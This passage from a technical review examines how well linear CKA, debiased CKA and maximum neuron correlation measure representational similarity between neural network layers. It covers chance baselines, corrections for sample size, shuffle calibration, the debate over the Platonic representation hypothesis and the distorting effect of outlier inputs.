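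| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 25 of 25 | 300 of 300 (100%) | 12.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 31 of 31 | 376 of 465 (81%) | 12.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 30 of 31 | 182 of 465 (39%) | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 26 of 27 | 125 of 351 (36%) | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 46 of 47 | 200 of 1,081 (19%) | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 32 of 35 | 114 of 595 (19%) | 3.6 |

In all 13 models, at least 91% of pairs of neighbouring layers scored at least 0.8. Among the other pairs, the share ranged from 19% to 100%, and in 12 of the models it was lower than for neighbours. Neighbouring layers are therefore the most alike, as in the older models. The counts also support the claim that many distant layers score highly.

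Gemma-2-2B is unusual because even its first and last layers scored at least 0.8 with each other. Either its 26 layers barely change how the passages are arranged relative to one another, or a few directions with very large variance determine the score. The second explanation seems more likely. A later section describes how a handful of inputs can make whole blocks of layers look alike.

Using only 512 inputs can also inflate the scores. Qwen2.5-7B has 3,584 neurons per layer, and with 512 inputs, two unrelated layers of that width would score about 0.875 if their variance were spread evenly over all directions (the next section explains why). Real layers concentrate their variance in fewer directions, which lowers this chance baseline, and most distant pairs in Qwen2.5-7B did score below 0.8. Still, a threshold of 0.8 has no clear meaning without the baseline for each pair.

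Usama and Jung then used such similarities to choose which half of the layers to delete. After a short period of recovery training, 12 of their 13 compressed models predicted text better than the versions compressed with ShortGPT, a standard method. They grouped layers by CKA in only four models and by cosine similarity in the other nine, so the result is weaker support for CKA than it appears.

*On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied linear CKA to LLaDA, a model that fills in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Nearby layers were again more similar than distant ones, so this pattern does not depend on left-to-right prediction. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the layers where CKA changes abruptly are also the ones that fine-tuning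 alters most.

### Matching MLP neurons across random starts

Gurnee and colleagues looked for matching neurons under the most favourable conditions, comparing GPT-2 models that had the same architecture and training data and differed only in the random seed. They used five models of each size, small and medium, and ran some further experiments on the Pythia family. They recorded MLP neuron activations on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection.

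For each neuron in one copy, they found the most correlated neuron across all layers of each of the other four copies, whereas maximum neuron correlation compares one layer with one other. They also kept the sign of the correlation, which is sensible for MLP neurons because GPT-2's nonlinearity passes large positive values and flattens negative ones, so a neuron and its negation are not interchangeable.

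As the rotation experiments in the previous section showed, even random axes can give a sizeable best correlation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after multiplying each of the other copies' layers by a random Gaussian matrix, which roughly rotates it. Let $v_i$ be the activations of neuron $i$, $v_j^m$ those of neuron $j$ in copy $m$, and $\tilde v_j^m$ those of its rotated counterpart. The excess correlation is

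$$\varrho_i=\frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j\, r(v_i,v_j^m)-\max_j\, r(v_i,\tilde v_j^m)\Big)$$

A neuron with a best correlation of 0.8 and a rotated baseline of 0.2 in every copy has an excess of 0.6. The researchers called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) met this threshold, compared with 1.26% in Pythia-160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small.

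These percentages depend heavily on the threshold, and the researchers say there is no principled way to choose one. The follow-up study *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* applied three thresholds to GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens. The table gives the percentage of neurons that passed each threshold.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.4 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.6 |
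|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

Changing the threshold by 0.1 roughly halves or doubles the share. Even at 0.4, nearly nine in ten neurons have no counterpart clearly better than a random axis.

Subtracting the baseline can also exclude genuine matches. If a neuron's rotated baseline is above 0.5, its excess cannot reach 0.5, even if another copy contains an exact duplicate. The baseline can be this high when the duplicate has far more variance than the rest of its layer, as in the earlier example with a rotated correlation of 0.95, so the test is harder for high-variance neurons to pass.

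Whether a neuron had a good match depended little on which copy it was compared with. On average, a neuron's best correlation was only 0.049 higher in the copy that matched it best than in the copy that matched it worst. The best matches also tended to lie at similar depths. So the few universal neurons seem to be a stable product of this architecture and training data rather than coincidences between particular pairs of copies.

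### What the universal neurons do

Universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally strongly active, as one would expect of neurons that each detect one specific thing. The inputs to other neurons' nonlinearities are instead roughly normally distributed. Universal neurons also tend to have large weights.

Gurnee and colleagues used several hundred automated tests to sort many of the universal neurons into families. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word and appears mostly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters of the alphabet, a universal neuron responds most strongly to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Others respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical feature such as negation, or a topic. One topic neuron is most active on places in Canada.

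In later layers, almost all the universal neurons have a clear effect on the next token. Some raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. Others lower the probability of a related set, and these become much more common at the very end of the network. Using only the weights, the researchers found the same shift from promoting to suppressing tokens in Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. This is evidence that larger models have neurons with similar roles, but it does not show that individual neurons match across those models.

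The follow-up study also tested whether universal neurons matter by setting them to zero, which changed the predictions of GPT-2 small substantially. Setting non-universal neurons to zero changed the predictions very little. According to the paper, these were all the non-universal neurons, or about 94% of the model's MLP neurons. It is hard to believe that removing so many would have almost no effect, so the size of the contrast is doubtful. The result is still consistent with the earlier finding that translation models depend heavily on neurons with counterparts in other models.

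More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one point in training were still universal at the next, and the share was above 90% in the last two layers. Most were already present a quarter of the way through training.

The follow-up used copies of GPT-2 small from the same public collection, so it is not an independent replication. It also does not establish whether universal neurons become rarer as models grow. Gurnee and colleagues suggested this as one possible explanation for the higher share of universal neurons in GPT-2 small, but size alone does not explain their three results, because Pythia-160M is also small and its share was as low as GPT-2 medium's.

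### Whole layers in models from different makers

*Towards Measuring Representational Similarity of Large Language Models* (Klabunde, Ben Amor and colleagues, 2023) compared 11 models with about 7 billion parameters, including Llama, Falcon and Pythia. It used prompts from Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, and HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It avoided the problem of mismatched tokens by recording only the last layer at the final token of each prompt.

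StableLM Alpha was dissimilar to every other model on Winogrande, while OpenLlama and OPT differed markedly from the others on HumanEval. The measures also gave different results about which models were alike, even though all of them are unaffected by rotations. The rank correlation between the four main measures' scores averaged 0.35 on Winogrande and 0.65 on HumanEval. Klabunde and colleagues concluded that representations do not seem to be universal.

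That study used linear CKA only as one of the measures in a supplementary experiment, without debiasing and with fewer inputs than neurons. The Winogrande comparison is also narrow, because every prompt ends just before the model has to answer "1" or "2". The models could differ at that point and still have encoded the sentences in similar ways.

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) recorded every layer of 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families at the last token of 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. In each model, they looked for the first layer from which a probe could predict better than chance whether the model would answer correctly. For the 91 pairs among their 14 main models, ordinary CKA averaged 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it. They interpret this to mean that the models encode problems similarly but produce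 answers differently.

The low score after the decision point is more informative than the 0.875 before it. With 800 inputs, unrelated layers of 4,096 neurons would score 0.84 if their variance were evenly spread, so much of the 0.875 could come from the sample size. Untrained models also had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained models. The high score therefore does not show that the models learned the same thing. Having too few inputs cannot explain the low score, because it raises CKA. The low score could still exaggerate the disagreement if some of the models have a direction of very large variance that the others lack.

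The models' representations were more similar on problems that most of the models failed (CKA 0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on the hard problems and 0.89 on the easy ones.

Other recent scores fall between these extremes. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) applied linear CKA to instruction-tuned models on general instructions and trivia questions, using 5,000 samples to estimate how activations vary together and 2,000 others for evaluation. Many pairs scored above 0.5, which the paper treats as meaningful shared structure. But CKA has no natural cutoff at 0.5, and with a few thousand inputs and wide layers, the score expected by chance may not be far below that. *Beyond Neural Incompatibility* (2025) found high CKA between Llama 2 chat models of different sizes on HumanEval, with the highest scores between layers at matching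 depths. This extends the earlier result for BERT-base and BERT-large to bigger models, but the Llama models compared come from the same developer.

Wu and Khosla compared the second-to-last layers of 16 models from different makers, including BERT-style, GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. They used a related measure, representational similarity analysis, which ranks all pairs of sentences by how far apart they are in each of two models and then correlates the two rankings. Over all pairs of web sentences, the correlation was about 0.53. It fell to about 0.10 when they kept only pairs in which one sentence was among the nearest 0.5% of the set to the other, and rose to 0.31 when they widened the neighbourhood to 20%.

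So these models are fairly consistent in which sentences they represent as broadly similar, but much less consistent in how they rank near neighbours. Linear CKA would barely reflect this difference, because the large entries of the Gram matrix dominate its score. The finding is also relevant to the Platonic representation hypothesis (the idea that models converge on a shared representation as they become more capable), which the next section discusses.

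### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Models that start from the same weights can also diverge by different amounts, depending on how they are trained. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. When both methods reached the same performance on the new task, the reinforcement-learning models retained much more of their ability on other tasks.

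The language experiments compared Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct before and after training on mathematics, chemistry or software tool use. The comparison used random Wikipedia paragraphs, which were unrelated to the new tasks. Similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

Although the paper's plot has the label "CKA", these numbers come from a variant called CKNNA. Let $\bar K$ and $\bar L$ be the centred Gram matrices of the two models. CKNNA replaces the numerator of CKA with

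$$\sum_{i,j}\alpha(i,j)\,\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}$$

where $\alpha(i,j)$ is 1 if paragraphs $i$ and $j$ are among each other's $k$ nearest neighbours in both models, and 0 otherwise. The norms in the denominator get the same restriction. The formula has no correction for sample size. Since the score depends only on close pairs, 0.56 is not comparable with the CKA scores above. Supervised fine-tuning might have rearranged close neighbours while leaving the broad layout intact, in which case ordinary CKA would be much higher.

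The models had similar accuracy on the new task, so the gap between 0.94 and 0.56 does not simply reflect how much they had learned. The gap probably arises because reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already gives, whereas the supervised answers for mathematics and chemistry came from other models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o.

However, the change in a model's outputs explains the forgetting better than the change in its representations. In a small image experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, the change in output probabilities on the new task, measured by KL divergence, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in activations explained only 52% to 55%, and its relation to forgetting differed between the training methods. They did not test CKNNA as a predictor.

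### Where similar layers and different neurons both appear

The evidence for shared geometry with mostly unshared neurons is strongest for Pythia-160M, although it comes from two studies of different parts of the model. De Varda and colleagues found that the residual streams of two copies with different seeds agreed much more closely after a suitable rotation than along their original axes. Gurnee and colleagues found that only 1.26% of the model's MLP neurons had a clear counterpart across seeds. They found that most neurons in GPT-2 small and medium also lacked a clear counterpart, but they did not measure how similar those models' layers were across seeds.

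The part of the finding about layers is weaker in large models from different makers. It does not hold in the layers after the decision point, where CKA averaged 0.274, or among close neighbours, where the rank correlation was about 0.10. The differences between final layers in the 7-billion-parameter models are consistent with this.

Several high scores do not settle whether separately trained models converge. The CKA of 0.875 before the decision point is no higher than one might expect from the sample size and the score for untrained models. *Ventriloquist LLMs* reports scores above 0.5 without a chance baseline. The vision, fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning studies mostly compared layers within one model or between models with the same starting weights, and similarity between such layers is not evidence of convergence between separately trained models.

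No one has yet compared individual neurons across random seeds in models with billions of parameters, using both a rotated baseline and debiased CKA on the same activations. The largest model in which Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons was GPT-2 medium, with about 350 million parameters.

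## Width, depth and the number of inputs

Unrelated layers rarely score zero on linear CKA or maximum neuron correlation. Both measures are positive even for two activation matrices of independent random numbers, and this chance baseline depends on the number of inputs and the widths of the layers.

### What linear CKA gives to random numbers

Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each have $n$ inputs and $d$ neurons, and every activation is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Each diagonal entry of either Gram matrix is an input's dot product with itself. This is a sum of $d$ squares, so it is close to $d$. Each off-diagonal entry is a sum of $d$ products of independent numbers, so its mean is 0 and the mean of its square is $d$. Centring changes these values only slightly when $n$ is large.

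In CKA's numerator, the products of matching off-diagonal entries are as often negative as positive, so they roughly cancel. The $n$ diagonal products are all close to $d^2$ and cannot cancel. The squared length of each table is about $nd^2$ from the diagonal plus $n^2d$ from the rest, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

With 768 neurons and 1,000 inputs, two layers of pure noise score about 0.43. With 40,000 inputs they score 0.02. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the version for unequal widths:

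$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_X)(1+n/d_Y)}}$$

Related layers also score too high. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues, includes a model in which each neuron of $X$ combines a signal shared with one neuron of $Y$ with noise of its own. If the two neurons in each pair have a correlation of $\rho$, CKA would be $\rho^2$ with unlimited inputs. By the reasoning above, the score on $n$ inputs is about $(d+\rho^2n)/(d+n)$. For $\rho=0.5$ and 1,000 inputs, the true value is 0.25, but layers of width 768 score 0.58 and layers of width 4,096 score 0.85. A wider pair of models can therefore score much higher than a narrower pair that is equally similar.

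### Why real layers have lower baselines

Random numbers spread their variance evenly over all directions, and real layers don't. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, use an exact formula for the average CKA over all possible ways of shuffling the rows of one layer:

$$\text{chance CKA}=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},\qquad \mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

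The $\lambda_i$ are proportional to the variances along a layer's principal directions. The participation ratio, PR, is an effective number of dimensions. It equals $r$ when $r$ directions share the variance equally, and is close to 1 when a single direction accounts for nearly all of it.

Suppose one direction of a 768-neuron layer holds half the variance and the other 767 directions share the rest equally. The participation ratio is about 4, and with 1,000 inputs the chance baseline for two such layers is 0.004 instead of 0.43. The baselines of 0.84 and 0.875 in the previous section assumed an even spread. Calculating the true baselines would require only each layer's activations, since the formula doesn't depend on how the two layers relate.

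### What maximum neuron correlation gives to random numbers

Over $n$ inputs, the correlation between two unrelated neurons averages zero and has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt n$, or 0.03 for 1,000 inputs. That would be harmless for a single pair, but maximum neuron correlation searches through $d$ candidates and keeps the largest. The largest of $M$ independent normal values typically lies about $\sqrt{2\ln M}$ standard deviations above the mean. Because the measure ignores signs, each candidate has two chances to produce a large value, so $M=2d$ and

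$$\text{chance MaxCorr}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2d)}{n}}$$

This gives 0.12 for 768 neurons and 1,000 inputs. The formula slightly overestimates the baseline, and a more accurate approximation for the largest of many normal values gives about 0.10. The table compares the two baselines using the simple formulas.

| Inputs | Width | Linear CKA | Maximum neuron correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 768 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
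| 1,000 | 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| 40,000 | 768 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 40,000 | 4,096 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

Width hardly matters for maximum neuron correlation, since it enters only through a logarithm. Only the width of the layer being searched counts, so the baseline is slightly higher from a narrow layer to a wide one than in the other direction.

Rarely active neurons are a bigger problem. Suppose a layer has 3,072 MLP neurons, each active on exactly one of 1,000 inputs, chosen at random. For a similar neuron in another model, there is a 95% chance that at least one of the 3,072 is active on the same input, which gives the two neurons a correlation of exactly 1. The formula assumes roughly normal correlations and would give 0.13 here. Large samples help because a neuron active on hundreds of inputs is very unlikely to share them all with another neuron by chance.

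One can also remove the baseline by choosing each neuron's partner on half of the inputs and measuring the correlation on the other half, keeping the sign found in the first half. The correlations between unrelated neurons then average zero. De Varda and colleagues used separate sentences for the two steps. The random rotations in their study and in Gurnee and colleagues' serve a different purpose from a chance baseline, which requires breaking the match between inputs. A rotation keeps the inputs matched, so the rotated score still reflects whatever the two layers have in common.

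### Dropping self-comparisons

In the derivation for linear CKA, all of the chance score came from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, where each input meets itself. Song and colleagues (2012) derived an estimate of HSIC, the unnormalised numerator of CKA, that leaves these self-comparisons out. The computation starts from the uncentred Gram matrix $K$ and sets its diagonal to zero. It then centres every off-diagonal entry:

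$$\tilde K_{ij}=K_{ij}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_l K_{il}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_k K_{kj}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k,l}K_{kl}$$

The diagonal stays at zero. The correction uses smaller divisors than the $n$ and $n^2$ of ordinary centring to make up for the missing entries. Debiased CKA is the cosine between the two corrected tables, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

A negative debiased CKA score means that two layers are less similar than they would be, on average, if their inputs were paired at random. In a small example, a layer has one neuron whose activations on four inputs are 1, 1, −1 and −1, and we compare it with a copy whose inputs are in random order. The neuron splits the inputs into two pairs. There are three ways to do this, so the copy makes the same split one time in three. Ordinary CKA is 1 when the splits match and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/3, as given by the participation-ratio formula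 for one dimension and four inputs. Debiased CKA is 1 when the splits match and −0.5 otherwise, so it averages 0.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) tested the correction on random and real data in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 neurons with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 neurons. The formula for unequal widths predicts that ordinary CKA will rise from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. In their test, ordinary CKA rose steeply, while debiased CKA stayed at zero.

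They then compared two image networks with human fMRI responses to 720 pictures and magnetoencephalography (MEG) responses to 1,854 pictures. MEG measures the magnetic fields of brain activity. They repeated each comparison after shuffling the pictures in the brain data and after replacing the data with random numbers. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the real fMRI data than for the shuffled data, and it was the same for real and shuffled MEG data. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled and random data and slightly positive for the real fMRI data. It also recovered the known pattern that early visual areas of the brain best match early layers of the network.

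Random numbers gave higher ordinary CKA scores than shuffled brain data. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure typical of brain recordings. A simpler explanation is the difference in participation ratio, which measures the effective number of dimensions. Shuffling preserves the brain data's few effective dimensions, whereas independent random numbers have many more and therefore a higher baseline.

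### When the recorded neurons are only a sample

An electrode array records a few hundred neurons out of millions, and this causes a bias in the opposite direction. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA comes out too low if we want the similarity of the whole populations. Let $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ be the participation ratios of the two populations, and $d_X$ and $d_Y$ the numbers of neurons recorded. If all neurons have the same variance, then on average

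$$\text{debiased CKA}\approx\frac{\text{true CKA}}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{d_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{d_Y}\right)}}$$

For two samples of 200 neurons from the same 300-dimensional population, the true CKA is 1 and the formula gives 0.40.

The cause is easier to see when CKA is written in terms of neurons. The denominator sums the squared dot products of all pairs of neurons within a layer, including each neuron paired with itself. The numerator pairs neurons from two separate samples, so it has no self-pairs. Chun and colleagues therefore leave the self-pairs out of the denominator, in addition to using Song and colleagues' correction for inputs. They tested their estimate on recordings from two monkeys, comparing separate sets of electrodes in the same brain area of the same animal, which should score 1. Their estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes, while ordinary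 and debiased CKA were far too low.

They also correct Murphy and colleagues, who inferred from the random matrices that debiased CKA does not depend on the number of neurons. This inference holds only when the true similarity is zero, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

This correction is usually wrong for a transformer, because a researcher can read every neuron in a layer, which makes the layer the whole population. Two infinite populations of independent noise show how much the choice matters. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) points out that the true CKA between these populations is 1 if the recorded neurons count as samples. In both populations, any two different inputs have an average dot product of zero, so the inputs have the same arrangement. For two fixed layers of noise, the true CKA is 0. The formula $d/(n+d)$ gives both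 values, since it approaches 1 as the number of neurons $d$ grows and 0 as the number of inputs $n$ grows. Someone comparing two transformer layers wants the value for fixed layers.

Leaving out the self-pairs also makes the score depend on the choice of axes. Rotating a layer onto its principal directions makes its neurons uncorrelated, so without the self-pairs the denominator is almost zero. This rotation would not change ordinary or debiased CKA. Gröger and colleagues found a similar problem in simulations with independent neurons, where this estimator stayed near its maximum for layers with a shared signal, far above debiased CKA. The correction makes sense for transformers only when researchers record a random subset of neurons, for instance to save memory.

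### A distance with an unbiased estimator

Debiased CKA is not exactly unbiased, even though its numerator and the terms in its denominator are, because a ratio of unbiased estimates is generally biased. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be unbiased in general if the neurons are a sample. In their counterexample, every neuron in the first population follows the same pattern. A neuron in the second follows that pattern with probability $p$ and an unrelated one otherwise. The true CKA is

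$$\frac{p}{\sqrt{2p^2-2p+1}}$$

The number of recorded neurons with the first pattern follows a binomial distribution, so the average of any estimator is a polynomial in $p$. The true CKA is not a polynomial in $p$, so no estimator's average can equal it over a whole range of $p$.

The researchers turn instead to a distance built from the same parts:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\mathrm{HSIC}(X,X)+\mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y)-2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)$$

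CKA is the cosine between two centred tables, whereas the centred kernel distance (CKD) is the distance between them. There is no division, so unbiased estimates of the three terms give an unbiased estimate of the squared distance. With $M$ inputs and $N$ neurons sampled from each population, the average squared error of that estimate is at most proportional to

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2\left(\frac1M+\frac2N\right)+\left(\frac1M+\frac2N\right)^2$$

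For a given distance, the error therefore shrinks roughly as $1/M+1/N$, regardless of how complex the inputs are. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the sum in brackets is 0.003. Raising the inputs to 40,000 lowers it only to 0.002, because the neuron term remains. Xiong and colleagues therefore advise experimenters who record from brains to sample about as many neurons as inputs. If all of a transformer's neurons are recorded, the neuron term should not apply, and adding inputs keeps reducing the error.

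The distance depends on scale, which is a serious drawback for comparing models. Doubling all the activations of one layer changes the distance, even though the inputs keep the same arrangement. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this and don't recommend the distance over CKA as a general measure.

### Calibrating a score by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. It has four steps:

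1. Compute the score on the correctly matched inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one activation matrix and compute the score again, at least 200 times.
3. Sort all the scores, including the original, and find the threshold $\tau$ that about 95% of them do not exceed.
4. Subtract the threshold from the original score and rescale the result so that a perfect score is still 1:

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

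Shuffling breaks the pairing of inputs between layers but leaves each layer's own activations unchanged, so the baseline reflects a layer's effective dimensions or its rarely active neurons. The rescaling also recovers the true CKA in the earlier model of a shared signal, where layers of width 768 with a true CKA of 0.25 scored 0.576 and the chance baseline was 0.434. With 1,000 inputs, scores barely vary between shuffles, so $\tau$ is close to that baseline and the rescaled score is $(0.576-0.434)/(1-0.434)=0.25$.

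The shuffled scores also give a p-value, which is the fraction of all scores, including the original, that are at least as high as the original. With 500 shuffles, it cannot fall below 1/501, or about 0.002. Shuffling takes little computation for CKA because it only reorders an existing Gram matrix. On an old graphics card, 200 shuffles took 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

The test assumes that rows are interchangeable, but neighbouring tokens are not, so a study with one row per token would have to keep passages together when shuffling.

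### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Studies often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 layer pairs and two 48-layer models have 2,304, so deeper models are more likely to get a high score by chance. In simulations with layers of pure noise, Gröger and colleagues found that the best CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

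With a thousand inputs, chance probably raises the highest score very little. Shi and colleagues calculate that debiased CKA varies by only about $\sqrt2/n$ between shuffles, or 0.0014 for 1,000 inputs. If ordinary CKA varies by a similar amount, the highest score among 1,000 unrelated pairs would exceed the average by less than 0.01. Differences between layers matter more, because the highest score tends to come from layers with many effective dimensions, which have the highest baselines. Deeper models are also usually wider.

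Gröger and colleagues correct for the search by applying each shuffle to all layers of one model at once. They recompute the score for every pair, keep the highest, and set the threshold from these maxima. In their simulations, calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum did not fully remove the inflation.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. As part of their evidence, they ran pictures through vision models and the matching captions through language models. More capable language models had representations more similar to those of the vision models.

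The main measure was the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each picture and its caption, one finds the 10 closest pictures in the vision model and the 10 closest captions in the language model, then calculates the fraction of those pictures whose own captions are among the 10. The chance baseline is $k/(n-1)$ for $k$ neighbours and $n$ inputs, so it does not depend on width. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01.

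Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models (204 pairs) on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. The narrowest models had about a fifth as many neurons per layer as inputs, and the widest had eight times as many. If the layers contained only noise of equal variance, ordinary CKA would be about 0.16 between two of the narrowest layers and 0.89 between two of the widest. For each pair of models, they took the best score over all pairs of layers. The table gives the correlation between a language model's capability and its similarity to the vision models, before and after calibration.

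| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with an RBF kernel | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 10 neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap, 100 neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance, on both CKA and neighbour overlap, but the increase in CKA with capability mostly disappeared. The researchers concluded that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall layout, which they named the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, because models that agree on the whole layout must also agree on neighbours. CKA with a very narrow RBF kernel, which depends on exact distances between close inputs, was no higher than chance for most pairs, so models did not even agree on how close the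 neighbours were.

The correlation for debiased CKA fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration. This is puzzling because the chance average of debiased CKA is zero at any width, so calibration should subtract almost nothing. When Shi and colleagues calibrated debiased CKA in four families of language models, its trend with model size changed by 0.06 or less.

### A reply to the recalculation

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold for a maximum over layer pairs lies close to the highest chance baseline of any pair, even if a different pair has the best evidence of similarity. Suppose one pair scores 0.40 with a baseline of 0.10, and another scores 0.62 with a baseline of 0.60. The maximum is 0.62 and the threshold is about 0.60, so the calibrated score is about 0.05. The first pair alone would have a calibrated score of 0.33. The procedure is a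 valid test of whether two models have anything in common, but it can badly understate how much. If wider models also have layers with higher baselines, the understatement grows with model size.

They tested this on the same images and vision models. The table gives the rank correlation between a language model's size and its CKA with a vision model, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Best layer pair, uncalibrated | Best layer pair, calibrated |
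|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ, 0.56 to 7.1 billion parameters | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1, 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA, 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 70 million to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the three families where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the score. In Pythia, the score grew faster and the trend remained. When the researchers fixed the layer in advance, using either the middle or the last, the calibrated trend kept its sign in each of the four families. They concluded that convergence in overall layout is still an open question.

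This is a strong objection to reading the drop from 0.86 to 0.45 as evidence against the Platonic hypothesis, but it is not good evidence for the hypothesis. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA contributed only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The trends also depend on how one prepares the activations. Huh and colleagues' method clips extreme values and then scales each input's vector to length 1. With this method, the trend in CKA at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models, after subtracting the chance average, was 0.70. Without the clipping, it was −1.00. Removing the clipping also changed the trend in neighbour overlap from 0.84 to −0.92, so the Aristotelian hypothesis has the same problem.

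Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs. Koepke and colleagues (2026) found that it collapses on much larger sets of pictures and captions, and inferred that vision and language models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to using a fixed number of neighbours, which covers a smaller share of a larger set. Ten neighbours are the closest 4% of 256 images but only the closest 0.06% of 16,384. In their test, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with the smaller set to 0.0085 with the larger one, but stayed nearly constant when they increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the number of images. Even with 256 images, the models shared fewer than one neighbour in ten, so a strong trend with capability can exist even when models agree very little about close neighbours.

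## Outlier tokens and outlier dimensions

Linear CKA weights each direction by its variance, which grows with the square of the activations. One input or neuron with very large activations can therefore account for most of both Gram matrices and largely determine the score. An extreme input can also distort maximum neuron correlation, but an extreme neuron has no extra influence because the measure divides each neuron's activation vector by its length.

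### One extreme input

Suppose two layers have 10 neurons each, and all their activations on 10,000 inputs are independent random numbers with variance 1. The formula in the previous section gives a CKA of about 0.001. Now suppose we change one input so that each of its activations in both layers is either 300 or −300. Its activation vector in each layer then has a length of about 949, which is 300 times that of a typical input.

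For each neuron, the ordinary inputs contribute about 10,000 to the squared length and the extreme input contributes 90,000. When we take the dot product of a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the other, the ordinary inputs roughly cancel and the extreme input adds 90,000 or −90,000. The correlation between any two neurons, which was close to 0, is now

$$\lvert r\rvert=\frac{300^2}{300^2+10{,}000}=0.9$$

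in absolute value, so maximum neuron correlation is also 0.9. CKA sums the squared dot products over all 100 pairs of neurons. Within one layer, 10 of the pairs match a neuron with itself and have a dot product of 100,000, which gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100\times 90{,}000^2}{10\times 100{,}000^2+90\times 90{,}000^2}\approx 0.98$$

The two layers still have nothing in common on the other 9,999 inputs. The extreme input's activation vector can point in a different direction in each layer, since CKA ignores rotations. In wider layers, a less extreme input can raise CKA just as much. With 4,096 neurons, an input whose activation vector is 30 times the typical length raises CKA from 0.29 to about 0.97.

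If only one layer has the outlier, the scores fall instead. If we make the same change in one of two identical copies of the 10-neuron layer, CKA drops from 1 to about 0.035 and maximum neuron correlation to 0.32, although the copies still agree exactly on 9,999 inputs.

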